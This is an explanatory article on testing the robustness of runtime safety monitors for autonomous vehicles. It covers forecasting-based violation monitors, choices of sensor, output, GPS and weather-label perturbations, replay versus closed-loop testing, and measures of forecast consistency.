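# Testing the robustness of runtime safety monitors for autonomous vehicles: forecast consistency, fuzz testing and analysis of operating conditions

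## What a runtime safety monitor does and what it means for one to be robust

A runtime safety monitor is software that observes an autonomous vehicle in operation and warns when the vehicle is about to violate a safety requirement. After a warning, the vehicle can hand control to a human driver, switch to a less efficient but more trustworthy component, or pull over and stop. Runtime assurance, safety kernel, safety manager and safety bag are other terms for much the same idea.

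Traditional monitors check a vehicle's decisions and assume that its perception of the road is correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains why that assumption fails when a neural network handles perception. The network learned its task from examples, so engineers have no specification to check it against. It can be wrong with high confidence, and nobody can test it across its whole operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend the vehicle to work. A monitor that runs alongside the network is meant to catch what testing missed, but it may be no more reliable than the network itself. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck.

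An imaginary car only keeps to its lane. A neural network estimates from each camera image how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers to bring that distance to zero. The safety requirement is that the car stay within 1 metre of the centreline. The network is the monitored component, the learned part of the driving system whose outputs the monitor watches. The time of day, weather, road and other traffic make up the operational context of a drive. On one drive, low sun on wet asphalt creates a bright streak in the image, and the network mistakes it for a lane marking and wrongly estimates that the car is centred. The controller responds correctly to that estimate, so the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

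### Kinds of monitor

Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. One example is SelfOracle, which *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes and uses as a baseline. SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on the same images as the driving network. On the road, the autoencoder rebuilds every camera frame, and the monitor computes the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes much more accurately than strange ones, so a large difference suggests that the frame is outside what the driving network was trained to handle. The streak on the wet road might well trigger an alarm if few of the training images were like it.

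However, "unfamiliar" and "dangerous" are different properties. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images may fail on people in winter clothes, and a network whose categories include no dogs cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road. Ferreira and colleagues count both as threats, but they also argue that plenty of unfamiliar data is harmless and that some familiar data is unsafe, since even the best vision models make mistakes on images like those they were trained on. They prefer to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions.

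Other monitors estimate the component's uncertainty. One way is to use an ensemble. Ayerdi and colleagues, for example, trained ten driving networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and different splits of the training data. When all ten run on the same frame, how closely their outputs agree is a sign of how well the training data determined the output. Using the network's own confidence score takes less computation, but Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) note in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* that neural networks are prone to confident mistakes. They also note that many uncertainty methods need the network's weights, gradients or training data, and that a company that assembles a vehicle from other firms' components often has none of these.

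Both approaches stop at the component. Their alarm means that the network is probably wrong, or at least out of its depth, and leaves open what happens to the car. Monitors that predict a system-level violation go further and estimate whether the vehicle itself will break a safety requirement. (These three do not exhaust the field. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) also lists safety envelopes, which are formal limits on safe motion, and describes a monitor that checks whether a driving model's trajectory matches the model's own written account of the manoeuvre it intends.)

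### Why a perception error need not be dangerous

A car that fails to detect a parked vehicle far from its planned path has made a harmless perception error, but failing to detect a pedestrian on its path could kill someone. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) give these examples in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* and conclude that a fail-safe manoeuvre for every detected error would be impractical. Sharifi and colleagues describe another harmless error, in which a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it.

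The same holds for the lane-keeping car. If the network misjudges the car's position by 40 centimetres while the car is in the middle of its lane on a straight, dry road, the controller corrects for an offset that does not exist and the car ends up 40 centimetres off centre, well within the permitted metre. If the car is already 70 centimetres off centre in a bend, the same error in the same direction takes it over the limit. The error is the same size in both cases, so to tell them apart a monitor also needs the operational context as an input, meaning where the car is, how it is moving and what the road is like.

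Needless alarms are also a problem, because people will soon switch off a monitor that stops the car for every odd-looking shadow. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should raise safety without lowering availability, and so should intervene only for hazardous misperceptions. It notes that accuracy, precision and recall are poorly suited to evaluating this because they treat every misperception as equally hazardous.

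*EvoEye* (2026) traces some safety violations to inconsistencies that build up between modules, even when no single input or model appears anomalous. It therefore presents a monitor for complete driving systems that takes in messages from perception, prediction, planning and control together.

Several monitors now predict violations directly, though their requirements differ considerably. SPARQ, by Chakraborty and colleagues, takes the recent movements of the car and the vehicles around it, the road layout, the car's planned path and the output of a separate perception monitor, such as the estimated position of a vehicle the car failed to detect. It returns a safety score for the plan and, if the plan is unsafe, a corrected one. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a Taylor expansion, without learning, to extrapolate future states from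 past ones. It also derives an upper bound on the prediction error, assuming that the system and its controller behave smoothly. In all these monitors, each extra input can be noisy, late or wrong, and SPARQ is also exposed to the perception monitor's mistakes.

### The forecasting monitor, step by step

Sharifi and colleagues treated violation prediction as a forecasting problem, like forecasting electricity demand from past demand and the weather. Their monitor needs no access to the monitored component's internals.

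It starts from a safety metric, a number that expresses how close the vehicle is to violating a requirement. For lane keeping the metric at time *t* is the actual distance from the centreline minus the permitted distance:

$$y_t = |d_t| - d_{\max}$$

A negative value means that the car is within its limit, and zero or more means a violation. With a limit of 1 metre, a car 60 centimetres from the centreline has a metric of −0.4. The formula uses the actual distance, which the vehicle has to obtain from a source other than the network, such as GPS, because the network's estimate may be wrong. For a requirement about other traffic, the metric might be the time to collision, which a front radar can supply.

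The monitor then forecasts the metric from three inputs:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1:t+h} = g\left(h,\; y_{t-k:t},\; o_{t-k:t},\; x\right)$$

Here *y* is the series of metric values over the last *k* time steps, *o* is the series of the component's outputs over the same steps, and *x* is the operational context, which stays fixed for the drive. The forecast horizon *h* is the number of steps ahead the forecast covers. In the low-sun example, the metric rises slowly while the component's outputs keep placing the car at the centre. Each series may look harmless on its own, but together they show a drift that the controller will not correct.

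The function *g* is a neural network trained on recordings of simulated drives, and it uses the same weights for every drive. Sharifi and colleagues compared four existing forecasting networks and found the Temporal Fusion Transformer the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. They included one of the other three, DeepAR, as a strong baseline even though it cannot take the component's outputs as input.

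A single best guess would be a poor basis for a safety alarm, since the truth lies above a median forecast about half the time. So the network forecasts a probability distribution and the monitor uses its pessimistic end. An upper-quantile forecast is a value that the true metric should exceed only rarely: at the 0.995 quantile, 0.5% of the time. The Temporal Fusion Transformer learns such forecasts from a lopsided penalty, the quantile loss:

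$$L_q(y,\hat{y}) = q\,\max(0,\,y-\hat{y}) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\,\hat{y}-y)$$

At *q* = 0.995, the penalty for a forecast 10 centimetres too low is 199 times the penalty for one 10 centimetres too high. Training therefore pushes the forecast upwards until only about one true value in two hundred lies above it, at least on data like the training data.

The alarm rule is short. The monitor takes the largest upper-quantile forecast over the horizon and raises an alarm if that value is zero or more:

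$$v = \operatorname{sign}\left(\max_{1 \le i \le h} \hat{y}^{(q)}_{t+i}\right)$$

with the sign of zero counted as +1, which means an alarm. Sharifi and colleagues set the horizon at 3 seconds, the minimum time in which a person can react and take over at 30 miles an hour.

In an invented example, the lane-keeping car is 60 centimetres out and drifting. Its median forecasts for the next three seconds are −0.32, −0.22 and −0.12, which would give no alarm. At the 0.995 quantile they are −0.25, −0.08 and +0.08. The last is above zero, so the monitor raises the alarm, although the car will most likely stay just inside its limit. This is deliberate, because a higher quantile misses fewer violations, though it also produces more false alarms. The 0.5% chance that the true metric exceeds its forecast applies to each second separately, so the chance of this happening at least once in three seconds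 can be as high as 1.5%, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

The monitor was tested on two simulated systems. In one, an aircraft taxied along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane while a small neural network called TinyTaxiNet estimated its distance and angle from the centreline using camera images. The aircraft had to stay within 5 metres and 5 degrees of the centreline. Sharifi and colleagues ran 1,996 scenarios that differed in time of day, cloud cover and starting position. In many runs, the system made an error similar to the one with the streak on the wet road, following an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres away from it.

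The second system was a lane-keeping car in the Udacity driving simulator. Its network, Nvidia's Dave-2, computes the steering angle directly from the camera image, without first estimating lane position. The recordings came from an earlier study and covered 31 laps, one in clear weather and ten each in fog, rain and snow of rising intensity. They yielded 175 short episodes, under 1% of the volume of the aircraft data, so there is much less evidence for cars than for taxiing aircraft. The permitted distance was again 5 metres, which on that track left the car less than half a metre from the edge.

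In both systems, the simulator supplied the distance from the centreline and the description of the weather, and the weather stayed the same throughout a run. A real car would have to get both from instruments. In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, the doctoral thesis that contains the same monitor, Sharifi (2024) suggests GPS for the distance and weather satellites for the weather, but concedes that GPS responds more slowly than the camera. Sharifi argues that requiring a measurable metric is no great restriction, because a well-formed safety requirement should be measurable anyway. That is reasonable, but it does not establish how the monitor behaves when the measurement is 20 centimetres off or half a second late.

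### The definition of robustness, and the case for fuzz testing

Sharifi's notion of robustness addresses that gap. In the thesis's discussion of how industry might use the monitor, Sharifi urges developers to assess more than accuracy and speed, and defines robustness as "the ability of the safety monitor to provide consistent forecasts under perturbed inputs". A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, such as noise, blur, a delay, a lost reading or a wrong weather label.

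In the

 earlier example, the drifting car had a forecast of +0.08 and the monitor raised an alarm. If the GPS now places the car 5 centimetres closer to the centreline than it is, the third forecast might fall to −0.02 and the alarm would disappear, even though the car is in the same place and heading for the same edge. This is a lost alarm, which the monitor raises on the clean input but not on the perturbed one. Noise can also cause a spurious alarm, which the monitor raises only on the perturbed input although the danger is unchanged. This happens, for example, when a car is holding its lane safely and a burst of noise pushes one forecast above zero.

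Sharifi's definition needs a qualification before anyone can test a monitor against it, because some changes to the inputs should change the forecast. A monitor whose forecasts stay the same when the road ices over is useless, however consistent it is. So consistency has to mean the degree to which forecasts and alarms stay the same under perturbations that leave the true danger unchanged. The foggy laps in Udacity therefore do not test the monitor's robustness. Fog degrades the camera image, the steering network reacts, and the car drives differently, so the danger changes along with the input. The laps are still useful for showing how accurate the monitor is when the driving gets worse.

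Consistency alone does not make a monitor good. A monitor that never raises an alarm, for example, is perfectly consistent. DeepAR would pass any test that perturbed only the component's outputs, because it does not take them as input. Robustness is worth having when a monitor is already accurate on clean inputs.

There are good reasons to suspect that an accurate monitor might still be inconsistent. Ferreira and colleagues name simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because simple software is easier to trust. The forecasting monitor is not simple, since it is a neural network that monitors another neural network. In the thesis's opening chapter, Sharifi warns that similar inputs to the neural networks in driving components can lead to vastly different outputs, and there is no obvious reason why forecasters should be exempt. The alarm rule also turns a continuous forecast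 into a yes or no at zero, so a shift of a few centimetres near zero is enough to change the result. Bansal and colleagues explain that conventional runtime assurance typically forbids the monitor to use machine-learning outputs, and they allow it only under conditions for which they can prove that safety is preserved. Sharifi's case for the forecasting monitor rests on measured accuracy instead of proof, so the monitor's robustness has to be established by testing.

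The thesis calls robustness analysis methods "such as fuzz testing" necessary for evaluating monitors further before deployment. Fuzz testing is an automated search for failures in which a program repeatedly alters the inputs, keeps the alterations that come closest to a failure, and alters those further. It needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. For a monitor, the obvious choice is to count a lost alarm as a failure. A tester can run the search in open-loop replay or closed-loop simulation. Open-loop replay feeds recorded drives to the monitor, so the test cannot change what the vehicle did or how much danger it was in. Closed-loop simulation runs the whole vehicle in a simulator, where an alteration can change how the car drives and therefore how much danger it is in.

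Strictly, Sharifi claims only that robustness analysis is necessary, and gives fuzz testing as the example. The stronger claim that this analysis must include a search is still plausible, because the monitor's inputs consist of several seconds of readings from more than one source, plus the context, and a few hand-picked perturbations cover very little of that space. If similar inputs can produce very different forecasts, passing a test on one input is little evidence that the monitor would pass on another close to it.

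But this is only a recommendation. Sharifi reports no perturbation or fuzz tests of the monitor and does not include robustness testing in the plans for future work. The experiments measure how accurate the forecasts and alarms are, how their accuracy changes with the length of the history and the horizon, and how much time and memory the monitor uses. The thesis also demonstrates a regression-tree analysis that finds weak contexts, which are operational contexts where the monitor is markedly less accurate than elsewhere. Sharifi suggests that this analysis can also offer insight into robustness to variations in context, and in a loose sense it can. It identifies differences in accuracy between contexts, but it does not show whether the forecasts would remain stable if the monitor received the wrong weather label while the actual conditions stayed the same.

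*Dual Stress* (2026) shows that such tests are feasible. It reran the full test set for a navigation system's safety monitor under eleven perturbations fixed in advance, and kept every alarm threshold at its value for normal conditions.

### Robust component, robust monitor, and monitors that perturb

This literature also uses "robustness" to describe driving components. A driving component is robust if its output stays nearly the same when its input changes slightly. To test the network in the lane-keeping car, an engineer darkens a camera image a little and checks that the estimated position barely moves. This test does not involve the monitor. To test the monitor, the engineer alters the monitor's inputs (a GPS reading, the series of position estimates, the weather label) and checks its forecasts and alarms.

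Neither result implies the other. Every shadow may cause the network to make errors while its monitor still forecasts the resulting drift reliably, with or without jitter. It is also possible for a nearly flawless network to have a monitor that drops its alarm whenever the GPS skips a reading, a weakness that stays hidden until the network fails.

MarMot, built by Ayerdi and colleagues, causes more confusion because it perturbs inputs while the vehicle is driving. It borrows its method from metamorphic testing, which checks software by how its answers to related inputs should relate when the right answer to a given input is unknown. MarMot makes a copy of the current camera image that is slightly darker, higher in contrast, noisier, slightly blurred, or mirrored left to right. The driving network processes both images. For the first four alterations the two steering angles should be nearly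 equal, and for the mirrored image the second should be the negative of the first. The uncertainty score is the gap between the expected and actual second angle. If the original image gives a steering angle of 0.20 and its mirror image gives −0.05 instead of −0.20, the score is 0.15. The second angle is never used to steer the vehicle. MarMot smooths the score over recent frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold derived from the highest score on the training data.

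MarMot is thus an uncertainty monitor. It perturbs the component's inputs and treats inconsistent outputs as a warning sign. On a small physical rover, it detected up to 65% of the anomalies that came from outside the network, such as fog or an obstacle, and up to 100% of those that came from a faulty network. In the Udacity simulator, the figures were 54% and 88%. These rates measure how often MarMot detects trouble in the driving system, not whether its own alarms would survive a perturbation. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) takes a similar approach without generating altered inputs. Its monitors follow one long run of a deployed model and raise an alarm when two similar past inputs led to dissimilar outputs. These monitors, too, assess the robustness of the model they observe.

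MarMot's robustness would be awkward to test. A tester would add noise to the camera image and check whether the uncertainty score held steady, but the noise would also reach the driving network and might make the steering worse, in which case the score should rise. The forecasting monitor is easier to isolate. Its inputs are two short series of numbers and a few facts about the drive, and a tester can alter the monitor's copy of any of them without changing the camera image, the steering or the car's path.

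## Choosing the perturbations to test with

A tester can disturb any of the forecasting monitor's three inputs: the component's output, the measured safety metric and the context label. A tester can also disturb the signal that the component receives from the camera or the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The choice matters because a disturbance can change how much danger the car is in if it reaches the steering, but not if it reaches only the monitor.

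### The camera and lidar signal

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, each with a cause in ordinary traffic. A stone can crack the lens, mist or ice can cover it, and oncoming headlights can overexpose the image. A bumpy road can shift the lidar in its mounting, and beams from another car's lidar can interfere with its receiver. The paper's test program, FADE, imitates each fault with a formula whose settings control the fault's severity. For rain on the lens, the formula blends streaks of random noise into the image, and the settings include the streaks' length, angle and transparency.

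Such formulas can produce images that no real camera would record. Tian and colleagues checked their formulas by injecting faults into Baidu's Apollo driving system in simulation, then repeating the experiments on a real Apollo car. The car reproduced more than 60% of the safety violations, which partly supports the fault models. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes two further checks on artificial images, using the track detector of a driverless regional train as its example. The detector should score about equally well on real and artificial images, and the activity inside its neural network should follow a similar distribution for both. A team of experts sets the permitted differences in advance.

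For deciding which conditions to test first, the most useful work is by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 miles an hour while five object detectors process its camera images. The study averages the probabilities that the five assign to the sign, counting any below 0.20 as zero. Perception is good enough if the average reaches 0.75 while the car still has room to stop, and stays there. The stopping distance in metres is

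$$s_d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where *s* is the speed in kilometres an hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour and a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet.

The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction of the sign. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti. Of the weather conditions, fog and a low sun harmed detection most, and the detectors were least reliable when dense fog coincided with darkness. Even in clear weather, when a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, the average was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres of the sign. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, the average climbed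 to 0.68, fell to 0.55 over the next three metres and then recovered.

Two drives in a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign, gave similar results. At 10 miles an hour the average fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres from the sign, and then rose again. At 25 miles an hour all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance, and their outputs agreed closely, so an ensemble monitor based on disagreement would have raised no alarm.

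Vassilev and colleagues tested detectors, not monitors, on a single kind of object, and they describe selected cases without giving a failure rate across all scenarios. They also note that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. They used the dry-road stopping distance even in heavy rain, for which their own formula gives roughly twice that distance, so the wet cases are worse than they look. Still, the results are a good reason to begin with fog, low light and partial obstruction.

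If a tester adds errors only to a component's output and never disturbs the sensor signal, the test covers only the errors that the tester has thought of. Fog can shift a position estimate in the same direction for several seconds, and an obstruction can make a detection come and go. Independent noise added to the output does not reproduce either pattern.

### The component's output

Testers can also bypass the sensor and alter the perception system's output. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, call this hallucination injection. They define a hallucination as a false perception that the controller treats as real, whatever caused it. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights, through a gap between five vehicles with right of way. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Injection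 roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline of about one in a hundred.

| Injected error | What the controller receives | Odds of a collision relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles within a wide angle are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Every vehicle is rotated around the car, as if the camera were crooked | 2.52 |
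| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | An out-of-date picture of the traffic | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Every vehicle is too near to the junction or too far from it | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These figures depend on the error sizes that Nascimento and colleagues chose, which they did not calibrate to any sensor. Their linear drift could be as large as the vehicle's distance from the junction. For the lane-keeping car, a tester could do better by running the network on drives where the true position is known, subtracting the true positions from its estimates, and adding the resulting sequences of errors to other drives. Whole sequences are better than single values because they preserve how long each error lasts.

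A test that perturbs only the component's output may include errors that the component would never make, but a test without such perturbations covers only the causes that somebody has written a formula to simulate in images.

### The measured safety metric

A real car has to measure its distance from the centreline or its time to collision. GPS positions can jitter, shift sideways beside tall buildings, jump, or disappear in a tunnel. Radar can mismeasure both the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed.

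A tester should disturb the raw measurement and then recalculate the metric, because the same sensor error can change the metric by very different amounts. Time to collision, for example, is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose a radar reads the closing speed 1 metre per second too low. If the gap is 30 metres and closes at 10 metres per second, the true time to collision is 3 seconds and the measured one is 3.3 seconds. If the gap is 6 metres and closes at 2 metres per second, the true time is also 3 seconds, but the measured one is 6 seconds.

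The sensor's data sheet is a starting point for choosing the size of the error. If it gives a standard error of 20 centimetres (an invented figure), the tester might try 20, 40 and 60 centimetres, which normally distributed errors would exceed about 32%, 5% and 0.3% of the time. Field data are better, because data sheets tend to describe good reception and errors on the road can persist for many readings. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports that vehicle testers can already measure position to within 1 centimetre by combining inertial sensors with corrected satellite positioning. Production cars do not carry that equipment, but an engineer could mount it beside an ordinary receiver for a few weeks and record the difference between the two positions.

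The perturbations should include the metric. DeepAR was a strong baseline without the component's outputs, which suggests that the metric's own history contains much of the information needed to forecast it. GPS error is also the cleanest test of consistency, as long as the controller does not use the same receiver.

### The context label

The weather label may be wrong because the nearest weather station is miles away or the last update is an hour old, and an old map may give the wrong type of road. The tester has to choose which labels to get wrong and how often, because these errors have no numerical size to vary. Both choices can be based on logged drives. A person reviews the video, notes the actual weather, and counts how often the car recorded "dry" when it was raining.

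A test that only adds noise to the numerical inputs would miss the effect of a wrong label. If a monitor mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it may use a stopping distance that is half what the car needs. In the forecasting monitor, a wrong label also affects every forecast of the drive, and no later reading corrects it.

A wrong weather label will have some effect on any monitor that uses it. If the forecasts do not change at all, the monitor has probably learned to ignore the label. Testing with wrong labels is more useful for measuring the risk of relying on them, by comparing how many alarms are lost when rain is labelled as dry with how many the correct label adds.

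### Delay, dropped readings and drift

The duration of a disturbance also matters. Nascimento and colleagues simulated delay by freezing the perceived traffic for a while and then playing back the stored data late. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. A tester who tried only the shorter delay might have concluded that delay was harmless.

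The effect of a delay on a monitor depends on which inputs are late. If every input arrives half a second late, the monitor receives consistent but old data, and a three-second warning shrinks to two and a half seconds. If only the GPS is late, the metric lags behind the component's outputs. A car drifting outwards at 20 centimetres per second then appears 10 centimetres closer to the centre than it is, which is enough to cancel the alarm in the earlier example, where the highest forecast was +0.08. This case is realistic because GPS is slower than the camera.

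The effect of a dropped reading depends on what the software puts in the gap. If it repeats the last value, it hides any drift since then. If it inserts a zero, the monitor receives a metric of zero, meaning the car is exactly at its limit. A tester should remove both single readings and long runs of them, because an outage in a tunnel can last longer than the history the monitor uses.

Slow GPS drift is particularly hard for the forecasting monitor to handle. When the car is driving perfectly, a GPS error that grows outwards may cause a spurious alarm, because it produces the same pattern as the drive with the low sun, in which the metric rises while a component keeps placing the car at the centre. An error that grows inwards can hide a real departure from the lane and cause a lost alarm. The tester therefore has to try both directions.

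### Replay or closed loop

If a perturbation changes the monitor's alarm during open-loop replay, the change is always an inconsistency, because the recording fixes the car's path and the danger it faces. In closed-loop simulation, a perturbation may make the car swerve, and the forecast should then change.

In a hypothetical recording, the lane-keeping car drives in clear weather on a straight road, 20 centimetres right of centre, so its metric is −0.80. A tester adds fog to the recorded images and reruns the network on them. The network now estimates that the car is 90 centimetres left of centre, so the monitor forecasts a violation and raises an alarm. In the recording, however, the car stays 20 centimetres right of centre because there was no fog to affect its steering, so the replay test counts the alarm as spurious.

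In closed-loop simulation, the foggy image also reaches the controller, which steers right to bring the estimate to zero. Since the estimate is 1.1 metres too far to the left, it reaches zero when the car is 1.1 metres right of centre. The metric is then +0.10, which is a violation. The monitor raised the same alarm in both tests, and in closed loop the alarm was correct.

The closed-loop result is the fair one for judging the monitor, because replay combined inputs that could not occur together on the road. In replay, the network placed the car far to the left and the controller did not respond. The monitor was trained on drives in which the network's outputs steered the car, so its forecast of trouble from such a bad estimate was reasonable.

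Replay is therefore the right choice for disturbances that reach only the monitor, such as errors in its GPS reading or weather label. It is cheap, it can use recordings from real roads, and the comparison is exact. Disturbances to the camera, the lidar or the output that the controller uses call for a closed loop. A tester can still alter the monitor's own copy of the component's output in replay, but that imitates a fault in the connection between the two and not an error of perception. (The stop-sign study is in effect open-loop, since the car keeps a constant speed whatever the detectors report. That is a sensible way to compare detectors at equal distances, but it leaves open what a driving system would have done.)

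In a closed loop, a disturbance does not necessarily make the drive more dangerous. When Nascimento and colleagues hid the third crossing vehicle or added a phantom in its place, the odds of a collision fell to about a quarter of the baseline. Turning the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no leftward turn had a significant effect. They attribute such results to the layout of their junction, where all the traffic came from one side. The tester therefore has to measure the danger in every disturbed run and judge the forecasts by what happens later in that run.

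The undisturbed runs need as much care as the perturbations. Nascimento and colleagues compared two large groups of runs and report that errors meant to last a whole run reduced the average smallest gap between the car and the nearest vehicle by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. This is hard to accept, because a random draw decided whether each of these runs contained an error at all, and with their settings only about 18% should have. Even if the gap had shrunk to zero in every affected run, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres, so something else probably differed between the groups. The collision figures look sounder, because the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline when errors were rare.

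Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by running each scenario with and without the fault, and attributing a violation to the fault only if the run without it was safe. The same pairing would suit a monitor test, since it shows how the disturbance changed both the danger and the forecast.

### What should stay the same and what should change

A tester needs to know how the two runs in each pair should compare. Under invariance, which is consistency as defined earlier, forecasts and alarms should stay the same as long as the danger does. Under a directional relation, forecasts should rise if the danger grows, and any alarm already raised should stay on.

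To test the directional relation, an engineer might simulate the same drive twice, starting the car 30 centimetres nearer the edge in one run. The controller may quickly correct the difference, so a forecast that stays level or falls counts as a failure only if the engineer has first confirmed that the true metric is higher over the next three seconds.

A monitor that never raises an alarm passes every invariance test, so directional tests are needed to expose it. Invariance tests are also needed, because a monitor whose forecasts change sharply with any change in its inputs may do well on directional tests but raise alarms on a safe drive after a few centimetres of GPS noise.

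Noise complicates the invariance relation because it leaves the danger unchanged but gives the monitor less information about it. A forecaster that responds by widening its range of possible outcomes will produce a higher upper-quantile forecast, and perhaps an alarm. A cautious engineer might want that alarm, but it is spurious under the invariance relation, and the definition used here counts it as an inconsistency. This is reasonable for noise within the sensor's normal range, because the monitor has to handle such noise every day. Beyond that range, some extra caution is defensible. Caution does not justify lost alarms, so the tester should count them separately from spurious ones.

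### Natural, random and worst-case perturbations

Natural perturbations imitate things that happen on the road, such as mist on a lens or a late GPS reading. Random perturbations vary in size and timing by chance within a range. For worst-case perturbations, the tester searches a range for the disturbance that does the most harm. Researchers disagree about which of these matter for safety.

Schnitzer and colleagues argue for natural perturbations. For the robustness tests of their train's track detector, they take the conditions from the operational design domain: sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partial obstruction and geometric distortion. They exclude malicious attacks because the project's risk analysis found them extremely unlikely and because researchers still dispute the benefit of testing for them. The likelihood and severity of each condition help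 determine how well the detector must perform. Choosing conditions this way ties every failure to something that can happen in service, and it also guides which perturbations to combine. Tian and colleagues, who regard simultaneous sensor faults as rare, inject two together only when they share a cause, such as a strong light that overexposes the camera and also disrupts the lidar.

Nobody can show that a list of perturbations is complete. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and require a further search for unknown conditions that degrade performance. A published list also lets developers prepare for the test. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to standard test dummies but not to pedestrians who are dressed differently. They describe newer European rules that set requirements over a range of operating conditions, do not limit the possible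 test cases, and let authorities retest vehicles already in production.

Random perturbations are harder to prepare for than those on a list. If the tester draws them in the proportions found in field data, the tester can also estimate how often the monitor will fail, which is not possible with a list. Random perturbations also scale better than a grid. The 972 stop-sign scenarios combined five weather settings, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction, and one more setting at three levels would have made 2,916. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a basic limitation of their design and suggest random sampling or a guided search instead.

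But random trials easily miss rare failures, which is the main argument for searching for the worst case. If one disturbance in 10,000 removes an alarm, a thousand random trials have about a 90% chance of never finding it, while a large fleet could encounter it regularly. If a thorough search of all disturbances up to a given size finds none that removes the alarm, there is good reason to trust the monitor under the milder disturbances that usually occur. Tampering is another reason to search for the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues changed the colour, contrast and texture of the stop sign, and in clear weather the average probability fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, with the five detectors agreeing closely at the low point. The train project's risk analysis does not automatically apply to cars, because anyone with spray paint can alter a road sign.

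A search for the worst disturbance may find one that would never occur by chance. It can find a hundred such failures without measuring how often a driver would encounter one.

For road safety, the sensible compromise is to search for the worst case within the limits of natural conditions. Suppose an automated search finds that an alarm disappears when a GPS error of 5 centimetres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and one dropped reading occur together. The search may have needed thousands of attempts to find that combination, but if field data show that each part is ordinary, the combination will eventually occur on the road. An alarm that disappears only when every other GPS reading is wrong by 3 metres is a much less urgent problem.

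## Measuring how consistent the forecasts are

To measure consistency, a tester runs the monitor twice on the same stretch, or window, of a recorded drive, first on the original readings and then on perturbed ones. In the taxiing tests, each window held 9 seconds of history and the 3 seconds that the monitor had to forecast. Some forecasters, including DeepAR, build forecasts from random samples, so the tester should start both runs from the same random seed. Otherwise the forecasts would differ even on identical readings.

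The tester then checks how far the forecasts shifted and whether any alarm switched on or off. Both checks are necessary, because a large shift may not change any alarm and a small one may cancel an alarm that matters.

### How far the forecasts move

The simplest measure is the mean shift of the upper-quantile forecast. If *u* is the forecast on the clean input and *ũ* the forecast on the perturbed one, the mean shift over the horizon is

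$$\Delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left|\tilde{u}_{t+i}-u_{t+i}\right|$$

The two windows below are invented examples. The permitted distance is 5 metres, as in the taxiing tests, so a metric of −3.0 means the vehicle is 2 metres from the centreline.

| | Clean forecasts (m) | Perturbed forecasts (m) | Mean shift (m) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window A | −0.9, −0.4, +0.1 | −1.0, −0.6, −0.1 | 0.17 | Lost |
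| Window B | −3.0, −2.8, −2.5 | −2.0, −1.9, −1.7 | 0.90 | Off in both runs |

The forecasts shift more than five times as far in window B as in window A, but the vehicle in window B is so far inside its limit that the shift doesn't affect the alarm. In window A, a shift of 10 to 20 centimetres cancels the alarm. Vehicles spend most of their time well inside the limit, so an average over a whole drive would mostly reflect windows like B. The tester should therefore also report the mean shift for windows where the highest clean forecast is near zero, say within half a metre.

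The direction of the shift matters too. The forecasts fall in window A, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is, and rise in window B. The formula ignores the sign of each shift, so the tester needs a second average that keeps it. The signed average is not enough by itself, because it is zero when noise raises half of the forecasts and lowers the other half by the same amount.

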